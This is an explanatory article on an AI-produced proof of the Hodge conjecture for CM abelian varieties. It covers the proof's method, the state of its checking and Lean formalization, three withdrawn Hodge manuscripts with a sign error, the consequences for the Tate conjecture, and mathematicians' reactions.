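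The one-forms on S come from theta series, which are sums over the points of a lattice, such as the sum of e^(−πn²s) over all whole numbers n. The manuscript expands theta series as Taylor series and completes the coefficients with a Gaussian factor to get holomorphic one-forms. Stephen Kudla and John Millson had already used theta series to study cycles on ball quotients. Nicolas Bergeron, Millson and Colette Moeglin later used these series to prove cases of the Hodge conjecture for the quotients themselves. OpenAI's proof instead uses the quotients to produce cycles on other varieties.

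### Making sure the maps go to the right varieties

Every holomorphic one-form on S comes from a map to an abelian variety called the Albanese variety of S. The proof must find T₁, T₂, T₃ and T₄, up to finite-to-one maps, inside this variety. K acts on all four threefolds, so knowing that K acts on a piece of the variety is not enough to identify the piece. The proof must also determine the signs, which it does by reducing the geometry modulo a prime.

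The curve y² = x³ − x shows how this works. Modulo 5, the map Φ that raises both coordinates to the fifth power sends the curve to itself. With the point at infinity, the curve has eight points modulo 5, which implies that

Φ² + 2Φ + 5 = 0.

The eigenvalues of Φ are therefore −1 + 2i and −1 − 2i. In the numbers a + bi with a and b integers, 5 factors as (2 + i)(2 − i), and each factor divides exactly one of the two eigenvalues. Φ sends dx/y to zero modulo 5, since the derivative of x⁵ is 5x⁴. So modulo 2 + i, the eigenvalue divisible by 2 + i belongs to the class of type (1,0), and the other belongs to the class of type (0,1).

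For the ball quotients, the manuscript uses a cubic equation of the same kind,

Φ³ − D₁Φ² + qD₂Φ − q³D₃ = 0,

where q is a power of a prime, and D₁, D₂ and D₃ are Hecke operators, which are symmetries that average over related points of a space. The equation holds on the Albanese variety of a larger space of which S is a part. The points of this larger space describe abelian varieties with extra structure. The power of the prime that divides the relevant eigenvalue reveals one of the signs, as in the example. To turn this information about a prime into information about Hodge types, the proof uses a condition from p-adic geometry called weak admissibility. For a one-dimensional piece, this condition forces the two numbers to agree.

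This argument gives maps from S to the required CM abelian varieties. Xie points out that it does not use Jonathan Rogawski's classification of automorphic forms on unitary groups in three variables, a much heavier tool for the same kind of question.

### The step without a precedent

It remains to show that the integral is not zero. The manuscript does this by what Xie calls "fixed-input variation". Xie found no earlier use of this step in a search, and it seems to be what earlier attempts on the CM case lacked.

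The (2,0)-forms in the proof depend on a plane W with a Hermitian form, and each way of splitting W into two perpendicular lines gives two rows of signs. This is the natural reading of Xie's short summary, and it explains where the four-factor relation comes from. For the threefolds in T, take W to be K² with the form |x|² + (c − 1)|y|². The squared length of a vector can be positive for one value of c and negative for another:

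| Vector | Squared length | c ≈ 1.532 | c ≈ 0.347 | c ≈ −1.879 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | + | + | + |
| (0, 1) | c − 1 | + | − | − |
| (1, 1) | c | + | + | − |
| (1 − c, 1) | c² − c | + | − | + |

The first two vectors are perpendicular, and so are the last two. The signs of the four vectors are the signs of T₁, T₂, T₃ and T₄. For each value of c, every pair of perpendicular lines in W includes the same number of positive lines, so every splitting gives rows with the same sum.

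If ξ and ξ′ are defined using the same splitting, they are equal, and ∫_S ξ ∧ ξ̄ is positive whenever ξ is nonzero. The proof has to change the splitting used for ξ′ while keeping the integral nonzero. Continuity guarantees this only for small changes, and a change of sign looks like a large one.

Changing the order of the lines gets around this problem. For c ≈ −1.879, one line of the splitting is positive and the other is negative. If we choose almost the same two lines but list them in the opposite order, the signs in that column swap, as they do between T₁ and T₂ on one side and T₃ and T₄ on the other, although the lines have hardly moved. The integral depends on the pair of lines through a complex structure, which is a choice of what counts as holomorphic, and that structure has hardly changed either.

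The new splitting must also be rational, meaning that vectors with coordinates in K span its lines. Otherwise it does not correspond to an abelian variety. It must also be close to the old splitting in the other columns and at the finitely many primes that enter into the theta series. Weak approximation shows that a splitting can meet all these conditions at once. For ordinary fractions, it implies that some fraction is close to √2 and also leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 3. One example is 41/29, which is within 0.0005 of √2 and differs from 1 by 12/29, whose numerator is divisible by 3. The same principle gives a vector in K² that is close to the first line in two columns and close to the second line in the remaining column.

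During this process, the surface S and the part of the theta series that depends on primes stay fixed. Only the complex structure changes, for a value of c at which the form on K³ is positive in every direction. If S also changed, there would be no single integral to follow from start to end. Xie identifies the continuity claim as a central step to check, since every cycle for the four-factor relation depends on it.

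### How it compares with Markman's method

Markman's proof and OpenAI's both start with a well-understood object and then change something continuously. Markman deforms a sheaf along with its abelian variety, whereas OpenAI's proof changes only numerical data in the theta series, so it doesn't need to extend a sheaf or a cycle along a family. Xie's list of earlier theorems that the manuscript reuses does not include Markman's.

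The results overlap, but neither contains the other. Markman's theorem about sixfolds covers varieties with no symmetries beyond those of a quadratic field, and OpenAI's does not. OpenAI's theorem applies in every dimension and for every field K, but only to CM abelian varieties. On CM fourfolds, where both apply, OpenAI's work gives a second proof of a result that Markman had already finished proving.

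Xie classifies the proof as a new combination of known tools and considers the variation step its most original part. This assessment is provisional because the literature search behind it was not exhaustive. Xie also finds no new foundational theory in any of the 38 groups of results in the survey. Broe and Jiang know the subject well, but their paper cites the theorem without discussing how the proof works.

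The text is about 3,900 lines of source code long, and its signs may be the hardest part to follow. Xie lists three places where the conventions must agree: the normalization of the Hecke operators, the way a certain line transforms under symmetries, and the formula that connects eigenvalues with Hodge types. A wrong sign would be harder to repair here than in most proofs, because the signs decide which abelian variety the surface maps to. If the last sign in the row for T₄ were wrong, P₃ would have type (3,1) or (1,3) and would no longer contribute to a Hodge class.

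## How far the proof has been checked

By early December 2026 there was no public sign that anyone had completed a Lean proof of the CM theorem, so confidence in it still depended on people reading the manuscript. A Lean proof would check only that each step follows from the ones before it. People would still need to judge whether the formal statement means what the conjecture says and whether a person can follow the argument.

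### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A Lean check does not compare a theorem with the problem it is supposed to solve. Take Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Someone might try to state and prove it like this:

```
theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (h : Even n) (h2 : 2 < n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime → q.Prime → p + q = n :=
  ⟨0, 0, fun hp => absurd hp Nat.not_prime_zero⟩
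```

The proof is correct, but the theorem is not Goldbach's conjecture. The arrows mean "if … then", so the statement is only that there are numbers p and q which add up to n *if* they are both prime. The proof sets both to 0. Since 0 is not prime, the condition is false, and logicians count an "if" statement with a false condition as true. Replacing the arrows with ∧, the symbol for "and", would correct the statement, but this proof would then fail. A reader could catch the mistake by trying n = 8 and noticing that p = 0 and q = 0 satisfy the statement.

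Mistakes in a formal version of the CM theorem could be much harder to see. An abelian variety of dimension g is of CM type if a product of number fields whose degrees add up to 2g acts on it. Textbooks often begin with the case of a single field of degree 2g. If someone used this case as the definition in Lean, the theorem would still be true and far from trivial, but it would not cover the twelve-dimensional variety T from the previous section, whose symmetries form a product of four fields.

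A worse mistake would be to allow any smooth submanifold where the conjecture requires a subvariety. René Thom proved in 1954 that every rational cohomology class is a combination of classes of submanifolds, so the resulting theorem would hold for every rational class, whether or not it is a Hodge class.

OpenAI put the statement in a short "challenge" file and the solution in a separate file. A tool called Comparator checks that the statements in the two files agree, so a reader only has to study the challenge file and the definitions it uses to see what was proved. The challenge file often has `sorry` in place of the proof, but this does not mean that the proof is incomplete, because the proof is in the solution file.

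Someone still has to read the proof. noze found that OpenAI's own files listed its ten August results as "agent-reviewed", meaning that AI agents had reviewed them. According to Xie, the catalogue for the October release uses the label "unchecked". On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

Xie's survey covers 38 of the 372 groups of results. The main result was initially labelled as formalized in 19 of them, and the formal statement was judged faithful in 17 of those. Of the other two statements, one had been only partly inspected and the other had not been assessed. An AI system made most of these judgements, so they can help find obvious mismatches but are a weak guarantee against subtle ones.

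The survey also includes a Lean file that covers less than its manuscript's title suggests. The manuscript gives an argument that the largest set of mutually unbiased bases in dimension six has exactly three members. (These bases are quantum measurements for which the result of one tells you nothing about the result of another.) The Lean proof establishes only that such a set has at most five. The stronger claim depends on a numerical computation outside Lean.

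### Lean proofs, withdrawals and repairs

Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean proof. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. These 17 are about 2.4% of the original 722. That figure is best treated as a minimum, because four days is too short to read most of the manuscripts, some of which are nearly 200 pages long.

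Coverage varied a great deal by subject. Sorting the 38 groups in Xie's survey by the survey's own headings gives:

| Subject | Groups | Main result labelled as formalized |
|---|---|---|
| Combinatorics and computer science | 9 | 7 |
| Algebra, topology and related subjects | 12 | 8 |
| Analysis, geometry and mathematical physics | 8 | 2 |
| Number theory and arithmetic geometry | 9 | 2 |

These labels date from October. Xie later found Lean files, or reports of them, for two more groups, one in the first row and one in the last. Xie did not run any of the files through Lean, but others can. Leech and colleagues link to a separate rerun of the check for the zeta function result.

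The two formalized results in the last row, on the zeta function and on how closely fractions can approximate π, have short statements. The CM theorem, like several other results in the row, needs a great deal of background just to state. Its proof also uses theorems about compact quotients, how abelian varieties behave modulo a prime, and comparing different kinds of cohomology. A complete Lean proof would have to include all of these or take them from Lean's library.

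This makes a Lean proof laborious but probably feasible. OpenAI's formal proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions, fills 475 files because it also proves two major earlier theorems from scratch.

### The sign error in three other Hodge manuscripts

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts that claimed other cases of the Hodge conjecture. One was about Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds, and two were about K3 surfaces, a family that includes the smooth surfaces defined by one equation of degree four. Of the K3 papers, one dealt with products of K3 surfaces and the other with cycles that should link a K3 surface to an abelian variety constructed from its cohomology. These may be the three withdrawals that Leech and colleagues counted, since the numbers match and Xie's October survey already describes the eightfold paper as withdrawn.

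Lekili and Sheridan (2026) explain what went wrong in *Rigidity, flexibility, and a sign error*. The strategy in the three manuscripts was to find cycles through mirror symmetry, which pairs a variety X with a different kind of space Y, called a symplectic manifold. Y has a rule that gives each small two-dimensional piece a signed area. A Lagrangian in Y has half the dimension of Y, and all such areas inside it are zero. Under mirror symmetry, certain Lagrangians in Y correspond to objects on X whose classes come from algebraic cycles. So a Hodge class on X comes from a cycle if there is a suitable Lagrangian with the corresponding class in Y.

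A Lagrangian in the right class is fairly easy to find if it may cross itself. But the correspondence only works for *unobstructed* Lagrangians, for which certain counts of discs with their edges on the Lagrangian can be made to cancel. Each crossing has a degree, and a crossing of degree 2 can leave a term that does not cancel. The manuscripts therefore used constructions intended to give every crossing odd degree.

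For this they used a theorem that Tobias Ekholm, Yakov Eliashberg, Emmy Murphy and Ivan Smith published in 2013. It removes crossings until almost as few remain as topology allows. Suppose that Y has 16 real dimensions and that the number of even crossings minus the number of odd ones is −5. Topology fixes this difference, so at least five odd crossings must remain. The manuscripts took the theorem to leave exactly those five. However, the 2013 paper uses the opposite sign for the difference without saying so explicitly. Read correctly, the theorem leaves seven crossings in this case, six odd and one even:

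| | Odd crossings | Even crossings | Even minus odd |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the manuscripts assumed | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| What the theorem gives | 6 | 1 | −5 |

The proof fails because of the even crossing. Lekili and Sheridan show that this crossing always has degree 2, because the construction adds it so that the others can be removed. A small disc ends at this crossing, and the larger discs typically cannot cancel its contribution. The eightfold manuscript used a variation in which the Lagrangian is cut at each crossing and the pieces are rejoined, but this also requires every crossing to be odd.

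Changing a sign does not repair the argument. A correct version would need another way to construct unobstructed Lagrangians, which geometers already regarded as the main difficulty of this approach. Ludmil Katzarkov proposed the approach in 2009, and several mathematicians had tried it without success. Some researchers doubted the manuscripts before the withdrawal because unobstructed Lagrangians are usually rigid and the manuscripts built them with very flexible methods. Lekili and Sheridan do not assess the rest of the argument, but they think its other technical parts could be useful if someone finds a way to construct these Lagrangians.

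Nathan Humphrey was apparently the first to find the error and report it to OpenAI. A Lean proof would very likely have exposed it earlier. In Lean, the definition of the signed count includes its sign, so one cannot apply a theorem about one sign to a count with the other. The mistake could have survived only if the file had assumed the misread theorem without proof, and the assumption would then have appeared in the list of axioms.

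The eightfold manuscript may also help explain the optimism in September. It is dated 18 September, one day after The Information reported that OpenAI was close to solving another prize problem. If the method had worked, it would have been a new source of cycles for several quite different families of varieties. It is not known whether the report's source had this work in mind.

### What remains to check in the CM proof

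The error does not directly affect the CM theorem, because the theorem's proof uses no Lagrangians and does not depend on any other manuscript in the release. Readers can check the proof using only mathematics from before the release.

But the mistake is of a kind that could also occur in the CM proof. The withdrawn manuscripts took a correct theorem from the literature and misread its sign convention. The CM proof also combines formulas from several sources, and their signs determine which abelian variety a surface maps to. Xie describes the supporting arguments but does not certify them, which leaves three main tasks for a specialist:

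- **The nonzero integral.** The proof changes a complex structure and relies on the integral staying nonzero. Since the surface S is compact, it is enough to show that the differential forms change continuously over the whole surface. A reader must confirm that the theta series and their Gaussian factors do this while the data at the primes stay fixed, and that the rational splitting at the end is close enough to the starting one.
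- **The signs.** A reader must confirm that the sign conventions Xie lists are compatible. Rogawski's classification, which the proof avoids, could serve as an independent test, because it can predict which abelian varieties should appear.
- **The theorems from elsewhere.** For each one, the reader must confirm that its conditions hold. For example, the argument modulo a prime needs a prime at which the relevant spaces remain smooth.

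Whether the theorem states the conjecture correctly is less of a concern here, because it is the usual conjecture restricted to CM abelian varieties and there is no formal statement to compare with it. If someone formalizes it, readers will need to check the definitions of CM type and algebraic cycle carefully.

No one appears to have reported an error in the CM manuscript in its first two months. This is mildly encouraging, since readers found the flaw in at least one related manuscript within days. It would be more encouraging if many people had worked through the whole proof, but there is no public record of how many have. By early December there was also no sign of a seminar devoted to the proof, a revised version, or an exposition by a mathematician who had checked all of it. Xie's summary is the closest to an exposition, but it is about a page long.

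Mathematicians who cite the theorem describe its status differently. Broe and Jiang treat it as proved, and went on to conclude in November that the Tate conjecture, an arithmetic counterpart of the Hodge conjecture, holds for all abelian varieties over finite fields. *The Tate Conjecture for Ordinary Calabi-Yau Threefolds* (2026) says only that OpenAI "released a manuscript" on the subject. Life.ru, summarizing the Financial Times, reported on 28 November that the proof still had to be checked.

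Broe and Jiang know the area, and their wording suggests confidence in OpenAI's result, but citing it does not show that they checked the proof. Their reduction for a large class of fourfolds relies on Markman's theorem, so they could cite OpenAI's result as background without verifying it for that argument. There was even less reason to verify it for the article on Calabi-Yau threefolds, because that article's results were complete before the release.

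### Whether people can follow it

A Lean proof would remove most of the doubt about the steps, but it might not make the argument easier to understand. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reports former research mathematician David Bessis's view that relying on Lean may reduce what mathematicians gain from a proof, because people cannot always read what the computer accepts. One formal proof in OpenAI's release is an extreme case. It shows that random choices do not reduce the memory a computation needs by more than a constant factor, but its 39 files use deliberately obscure names throughout, so even a reader fluent in Lean would struggle to learn much from it.

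François Charton, an engineer at the AI company AxiomMath, told Physics World that proofs could also be translated from Lean into a sketch or a series of lemmas that a mathematician can work with. For the CM proof, this would be most useful at the step where the integral stays nonzero, because Xie found no earlier argument like it. Experts can compare most of the other steps with papers they already know.

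Nine mathematicians checked and rewrote the unit-distance proof. No similar group has publicly vouched for the CM proof, which is longer and draws on several specialties, and few people know all of them.

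## Dongryul Kim and the use of a proof that few may understand

Number theorists can use the CM theorem without having read its proof. In late November, Dongryul Kim told the Financial Times that the theorem had removed some technical difficulties from Kim's work, according to Life.ru's summary of the article. Kim thought it was good for mathematics that the problem had been solved, but did not know whether anyone understood the proof yet.

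Kim's remark is some evidence that few people understand the proof, though Kim did not say that nobody does. Kim works close to the subject and might well have heard of anyone who understood it.

### Why Hodge classes matter to Kim

The Kim in the article is almost certainly the Dongryul Kim who writes about Shimura varieties. In the cases that matter here, each point of a Shimura variety describes an abelian variety with some extra structure. The simplest examples are curves whose points describe elliptic curves. Hecke operators act on the cohomology of a Shimura variety, and so do Galois groups, which rearrange the solutions of polynomial equations. Number theorists compare the two actions to prove parts of the Langlands programme, a network of conjectures that connects polynomial equations with highly symmetrical functions.

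Often the extra structure is a symmetry of the abelian variety, such as multiplication by √−3. Polynomials describe this symmetry, so one can reduce it modulo a prime p along with the abelian variety. For Shimura varieties "of Hodge type", the extra structure can also include Hodge classes. In 1969, for example, Mumford described a family of abelian fourfolds, most of which have no unusual symmetries. Only the extra Hodge classes on their powers distinguish them from other fourfolds. One cannot reduce a Hodge class modulo p directly, because its definition uses integrals, but one can reduce a cycle, because it consists of solutions to polynomial equations.

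Daniels, van Hoften, Kim and colleagues had to work around this problem in *Igusa Stacks and the Cohomology of Shimura Varieties* (2024). A Shimura variety has an integral model, a version whose equations also make sense modulo p. When the extra structure consists of symmetries, the points of this model modulo p describe abelian varieties with those symmetries. The points have no such description for Shimura varieties of Hodge type. Mathematicians build the model inside a larger space of abelian varieties, and it is hard to tell which points of that space belong to the model.

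The four constructed an Igusa stack for these Shimura varieties. Roughly, it describes the abelian varieties modulo p, but treats two of them as the same if they are linked by a map whose degree is a power of p. Combining it with separate p-adic data recovers the Shimura variety. In *Uniqueness and functoriality of Igusa stacks*, Kim (2025) studied whether the stack is unique and whether maps between Shimura varieties produce maps between their stacks. Daniels and colleagues expected maps of this kind to help extend the construction to a wider class, the Shimura varieties of abelian type, which can be assembled from pieces of Hodge-type ones. *Igusa Stacks and the Cohomology of Shimura Varieties II* (2026), which the four had announced as joint work, followed in March.

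Life.ru does not list the difficulties that the CM theorem removed, but an informed guess is possible. Most points of a Shimura variety describe abelian varieties without complex multiplication. However, Mark Kisin showed in 2017 that, for a large class of Shimura varieties, every point over a finite field is related by a finite-to-one map of abelian varieties to the reduction of a CM point. If the CM theorem is correct, the Hodge classes at the CM point come from cycles, and these cycles reduce modulo p.

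This would save work because number theorists use many versions of cohomology modulo p, one for each prime number. A cycle has a class in every version, and these classes automatically match. Without the cycle, they have to carry the Hodge class into each version separately and prove that the results are compatible.

The theorem cannot remove every difficulty of this kind. The cycle's coefficients could have denominators divisible by p, which would be a problem for any argument that requires denominators not divisible by p. An integer version is not true for all abelian varieties, as Engel and colleagues showed.

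### The Tate conjecture

The largest known consequence of the CM theorem follows from two articles by Milne, published in 1999 and 2002. They prove that if the Hodge conjecture is true for all CM abelian varieties, then the Tate conjecture and Grothendieck's standard conjectures are true for abelian varieties over finite fields.

The Tate conjecture is a counterpart of the Hodge conjecture in which a symmetry replaces the condition on types. Suppose that the equations of a variety have coefficients in the field with q elements, which is the integers modulo q when q is prime. The Frobenius map Φ raises every coordinate to the q-th power. It acts on étale cohomology, a substitute for ordinary cohomology that works over finite fields, and multiplies the class of each subvariety of codimension c by q^c. Tate conjectured the converse, that every class that Φ multiplies by q^c is a combination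 of classes of subvarieties.

Take E × E, where E is again the curve y² = x³ − x modulo 5, whose eight points determine the eigenvalues −1 + 2i and −1 − 2i of Φ on H¹. On H² of E × E, the eigenvalues are the six products of two different members of the list

−1 + 2i, −1 − 2i, −1 + 2i, −1 − 2i.

Four of these products are 5, and the other two are −3 − 4i and −3 + 4i. So from the count of eight points, the Tate conjecture correctly predicts four independent curves on E × E. They are the reductions modulo 5 of the four curves over the complex numbers. For the graph of multiplication by i, one can use 2 for i, since 2² = −1 modulo 5.

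Modulo 7, the same E also has eight points, but the eigenvalues on H¹ are √−7 and −√−7. Four of the six products are now 7, and the other two are −7. Enlarging the field to 49 elements replaces Φ with Φ², which squares the eigenvalues, so all six become 49. The conjecture therefore predicts six independent curves, two more than over the complex numbers. The two additional curves are the graph of Φ, consisting of the pairs (P, Φ(P)), and the graph of Φ followed by multiplication by i.

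In 1966 Tate proved the conjecture for c = 1 on all abelian varieties over finite fields. As with the Hodge conjecture, the hard cases are classes of higher codimension that do not come from divisors.

### The standard conjectures

Grothendieck's standard conjectures from the 1960s are about cycles and their intersections. The conjecture "of Lefschetz type" predicts that certain cycles exist which reverse the effect of intersecting with hyperplanes. Mathematicians have proved only a weak form of it for varieties over finite fields in general. Milne (2022) explains in *Grothendieck's standard conjecture of Lefschetz type over finite fields* that this form follows from the proof of the Weil conjectures about counting points. Mathematicians proved the full statement for abelian varieties long ago, so the remaining standard conjecture for those varieties is the one "of Hodge type", which predicts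 the signs of certain intersection numbers.

E × E again provides an example. Let H be the sum of the horizontal and vertical copies of E, and let D be the horizontal copy minus the vertical one. Each copy has intersection number 0 with itself and 1 with the other. Therefore

D·H = 0 + 1 − 1 − 0 = 0 and D·D = 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2.

On any surface, a divisor that has intersection number 0 with a hyperplane section cannot have a positive self-intersection number. The standard conjecture of Hodge type extends this to cycles of higher codimension, where the predicted sign alternates with the codimension. On a fourfold, for instance, a two-dimensional cycle whose intersection with a hyperplane has class zero should have a self-intersection number of zero or more.

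Over the complex numbers, the signs follow from properties of Hodge's integrals, but these integrals are unavailable over finite fields. *Examples for the standard conjecture of Hodge type* (2024) states that the original evidence there concerned only divisors. Milne later proved the conjecture for combinations of intersections of divisors on abelian varieties.

### From CM abelian varieties to finite fields

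Milne's argument for the Tate conjecture has four main steps:

1. Taira Honda and Tate showed in the 1960s that every abelian variety over a finite field is the reduction of a CM abelian variety, after enlarging the field and up to finite-to-one maps. Call the CM variety A and its reduction A₀.
2. If the Hodge conjecture holds for A and its powers, every Hodge class on them comes from a cycle. Reducing these cycles modulo p gives cycles on A₀ and its powers.
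3. There may also be divisors on A₀ and its powers that do not come from A, like the graph of Φ modulo 7. Their intersections provide more cycles.
4. Now consider all the linear symmetries of H¹ of A₀ that respect the classes from both sources. Milne showed that when the two sources provide enough cycles, the only such symmetries are essentially those that Frobenius generates. So these symmetries respect every class that the Tate conjecture concerns, and a general theorem about symmetries and cycles then implies that each of these classes comes from a cycle.

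Milne's 2022 article reworks this proof for one variety at a time, which requires an extra condition on A to ensure there are enough cycles. The general theorem doesn't need this condition because it assumes the Hodge conjecture for all CM abelian varieties. The same assumption also allows the signs in the standard conjecture to be transferred from the complex numbers to finite fields.

OpenAI's theorem covers every CM abelian variety in every codimension, which is all that Milne's implication requires. Broe and Jiang could therefore conclude in November that the Tate conjecture holds for all abelian varieties over finite fields. Markman's theorem on fourfolds would not have been enough, because it leaves out CM abelian varieties of higher dimension. Milne's part of the argument is more than twenty years old, so nearly all the remaining doubt is about OpenAI's proof.

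This goes far beyond what mathematicians could prove before. In 2022 Milne combined the method for single varieties with Markman's earlier work to prove the Tate and standard conjectures for certain products of an abelian threefold and a CM elliptic curve, and for their powers. Milne considered these the first unconditional results on the standard conjecture of Hodge type in over fifty years, apart from those in a 2021 paper by Giuseppe Ancona. Milne also pointed out that if that conjecture had failed for even one abelian variety, the Hodge conjecture would have been false too.

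Two further consequences follow from older results:

- **Larger fields of characteristic p.** In these fields, adding 1 to itself p times gives 0, but they can be infinite. As *Examples for the standard conjecture of Hodge type* explains, proving that conjecture for abelian varieties over the algebraic closure of a finite field also proves it for abelian varieties over every field of the same characteristic.
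- **CM abelian varieties over number fields.** Number fields are finite extensions of the rational numbers. The Tate conjecture has a version over these fields too. For CM abelian varieties it is equivalent to the Hodge conjecture, because mathematicians have already proved the Mumford–Tate conjecture, which connects the two, in this case. The CM theorem therefore implies it.

None of this proves the Tate conjecture for other varieties over finite fields. Mathematicians expect that all the cohomology of these other varieties comes, in a suitable sense, from abelian varieties, but proving this would require cycles that link the two.

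The CM theorem also has a more direct link to Kim's field. In 1987, Robert Langlands and Michael Rapoport proposed a description of the points of Shimura varieties over finite fields. They derived some cases of it from three unproved statements: the Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties, and the Tate conjecture and the standard conjecture of Hodge type for abelian varieties over finite fields. By Milne's theorem, the first implies the other two. Kisin and others later proved many cases of the description by different methods. For those cases, the CM theorem mainly offers a simpler route to a known result, which would fit Kim's remark about technical difficulties.

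### Relying on a proof without following it

These deductions require only that the cycles exist. They do not use theta series, ball quotients or any other part of OpenAI's proof. Someone who works on Shimura varieties can therefore cite the theorem without working through its proof, much as an engineer can use a table of material strengths without repeating the tests.

Mathematicians often use other people's results without understanding the whole proof. The classification of finite simple groups takes up thousands of pages by about a hundred authors, and many who cite it have read almost none of those pages. A mathematician quoted in Live Science described a paper with twenty authors, each of whom understands only their own part. Number theorists have even relied on proofs with missing pieces. James Arthur's 2013 classification of certain automorphic representations, a standard tool in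 the Langlands programme, cited several papers that Arthur had yet to write. Others used the classification for about a decade before six mathematicians supplied most of the missing arguments in 2024.

But in these cases, many people each understood part of the proof. Specialists knew that the part of the classification on "quasithin" groups was incomplete, and Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith completed it in 2004 with a proof of about 1,200 pages. Arthur's readers knew which papers were missing. Possibly no human understands the step in the CM proof that all the cycles depend on. Kim has no author to ask about the proof, and the model that wrote it is not publicly available.

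The best reply is that a computer check can replace this kind of human assurance. Terence Tao told Live Science that requiring AI to write formally verified proofs "in principle, solves most of the problem" of convincing but incorrect arguments. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading advocate of formalization, took up formalization because he worried that human proofs were incomplete and badly documented. If the theorem is stated correctly in Lean, a complete Lean proof is more likely to be correct than a typical long refereed proof.

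This is a strong argument for relying on many of OpenAI's results, but the CM theorem has no complete Lean proof, so it has weaker support than the classification of finite simple groups. The risk of relying on it is manageable if papers state clearly which results depend on it. The risk grows when unchecked results build on each other, as they do in OpenAI's proof about Hilbert's tenth problem.

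### Understanding as the purpose of mathematics

Even if a Lean proof removed all doubt about correctness, some mathematicians would still think something important was missing. Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that understanding a result means being able to "make it fit in your brain" so well that you could regenerate it from the idea. If a calculator gave four million for 131 × 137, Buzzard would know it was wrong without multiplying, because the product of two odd numbers is odd.

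A person who understood the CM proof in this sense could do more than cite it. They might see whether its surfaces could produce cycles on abelian varieties without complex multiplication, which bears directly on the rest of the Hodge conjecture, or whether one can bound the denominators. The theorem's statement alone answers neither question. Aaronson (2026) makes a similar point about the whole release in *The Mathocalypse*, arguing that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 results could use them to do many new things, some of them practical.

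The American geometer William Thurston went further in the 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*, arguing that mathematicians should ask how they advance human understanding, and that counting theorems misses much of what they do. One example was the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a large computer calculation. Thurston thought the controversy that followed reflected "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof" and had little to do with doubts about the theorem.

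Thurston also described an experience that resembles OpenAI's release. In the 1970s, Thurston quickly proved a series of theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers. The papers assumed a lot of background, and much of the thinking behind them was hard for others to learn. Within a few years, people were leaving the field and advising students to avoid it because they thought Thurston was solving all its open problems. Thurston believed that plenty of interesting questions remained. Later, while working on three-dimensional spaces, Thurston put much more effort into giving others the background they needed, and that field grew.

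In *Mathematica*, David Bessis defends the related view that mathematics is a way of training intuition. On this view, writing out a proof is valuable partly because it exposes mistakes in how you picture something, and correcting them changes your intuition. A correct proof that nobody reads cannot have this effect.

The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that Gowers fears the "possible destruction of mathematical culture". If fewer people spend years becoming experts, within a decade or two the literature could grow enormously while no human community really understands it. The CM proof shows how this could happen, since following it takes knowledge of automorphic forms, p-adic geometry and Hodge theory. People usually gain this knowledge by working on open problems, and AI is now solving many of the problems that might have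 motivated them.

### Can understanding come later?

People who are comfortable using the theorem now can agree that understanding matters and still see no reason to wait for it. Mathematicians can study the proof now, and without it the problem might have stayed open for decades. The unit-distance proof supports this view, since mathematicians soon simplified it and reused its ideas. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, a 2026 post on his blog Persiflage, the number theorist Frank Calegari celebrated the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis while telling students that "understanding is the goal". He thinks that people who do mathematics to understand it have much to look forward to.

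In *oai-math-revised*, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) announced a public collection of improved versions of OpenAI's manuscripts. They say the originals can be hard to understand and can have incomplete citations. They invited everyone from students to professors to contribute and asked for volunteers to review the revisions in each subject.

This will work for the CM proof only if enough qualified people choose to spend time on it. Thurston's experience shows that people may not stay to learn a subject even when its theorems are correct and their author can explain them.

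AI could also help by rewriting the proof, answering questions about it and trying to extend it. It might even take over the work of understanding and applying new ideas, which Aaronson mentions as the exception to the argument for keeping people at the centre. Someone who mainly wants to know which statements about Shimura varieties are true might lose little if this happened. But for Thurston, mathematics without human understanding would lose its purpose, however many theorems it produced.

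People also need some understanding for practical tasks, such as noticing that a formal statement is wrong or deciding which questions to give an AI system. The Decoder reports that Tao expects proofs to go from scarce to overabundant, with people still deciding which results matter and how to present them. Those decisions about Hodge classes require specialists like Kim, but they can use the CM theorem without working through its proof.

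## Mathematicians' reactions in October and November 2026

In October, another OpenAI result, a zero-free strip for the zeta function (the quasi-Riemann hypothesis), drew far more public comment than the CM theorem. In November, Levent Alpöge and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, proved the full Riemann hypothesis. News reports about that proof are easy to mistake for reports about the CM theorem because both stories ran in the same week.

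### The first days

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the release on 6 October the start of "a new era of discovery", according to The Korea Daily's *AI Math Challenges* (2026). By that evening the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz was reading OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which she had worked towards for much of her career. Her husband, Aaronson, published her messages the next day. She found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". She said it listed earlier results without explaining why they applied, and many of its citations seemed irrelevant. She had to ask GPT-6 Astra what one central component was supposed to guarantee, and it pieced the answer together from claims throughout the paper.

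Moshkovitz also saw a lot to learn from the paper. The proof used a new error-correcting code, unlike the ones researchers in the area usually try. The paper also proved the conjecture's main consequences without relying on the conjecture.

The Unique Games proof had a Lean certificate, so Moshkovitz could assume that a baffling passage was probably correct and keep looking for its meaning. The CM manuscript has no such certificate, so if a passage about signs makes no sense to a reader, it may be badly written or it may be wrong.

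### "Mathematicians did not ask for this work"

The Association for Human Mathematics responded on 7 October that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done". In the full statement, published in AHM's *Statements* (2026), it rejected OpenAI's view that the release advances mathematics. The association called the publication of over 700 files at once "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. It did not discuss the CM theorem or dispute any particular proof. Terence Tao republished the statement as a guest post on his blog, with a note that AI had converted the file to the blog's format.

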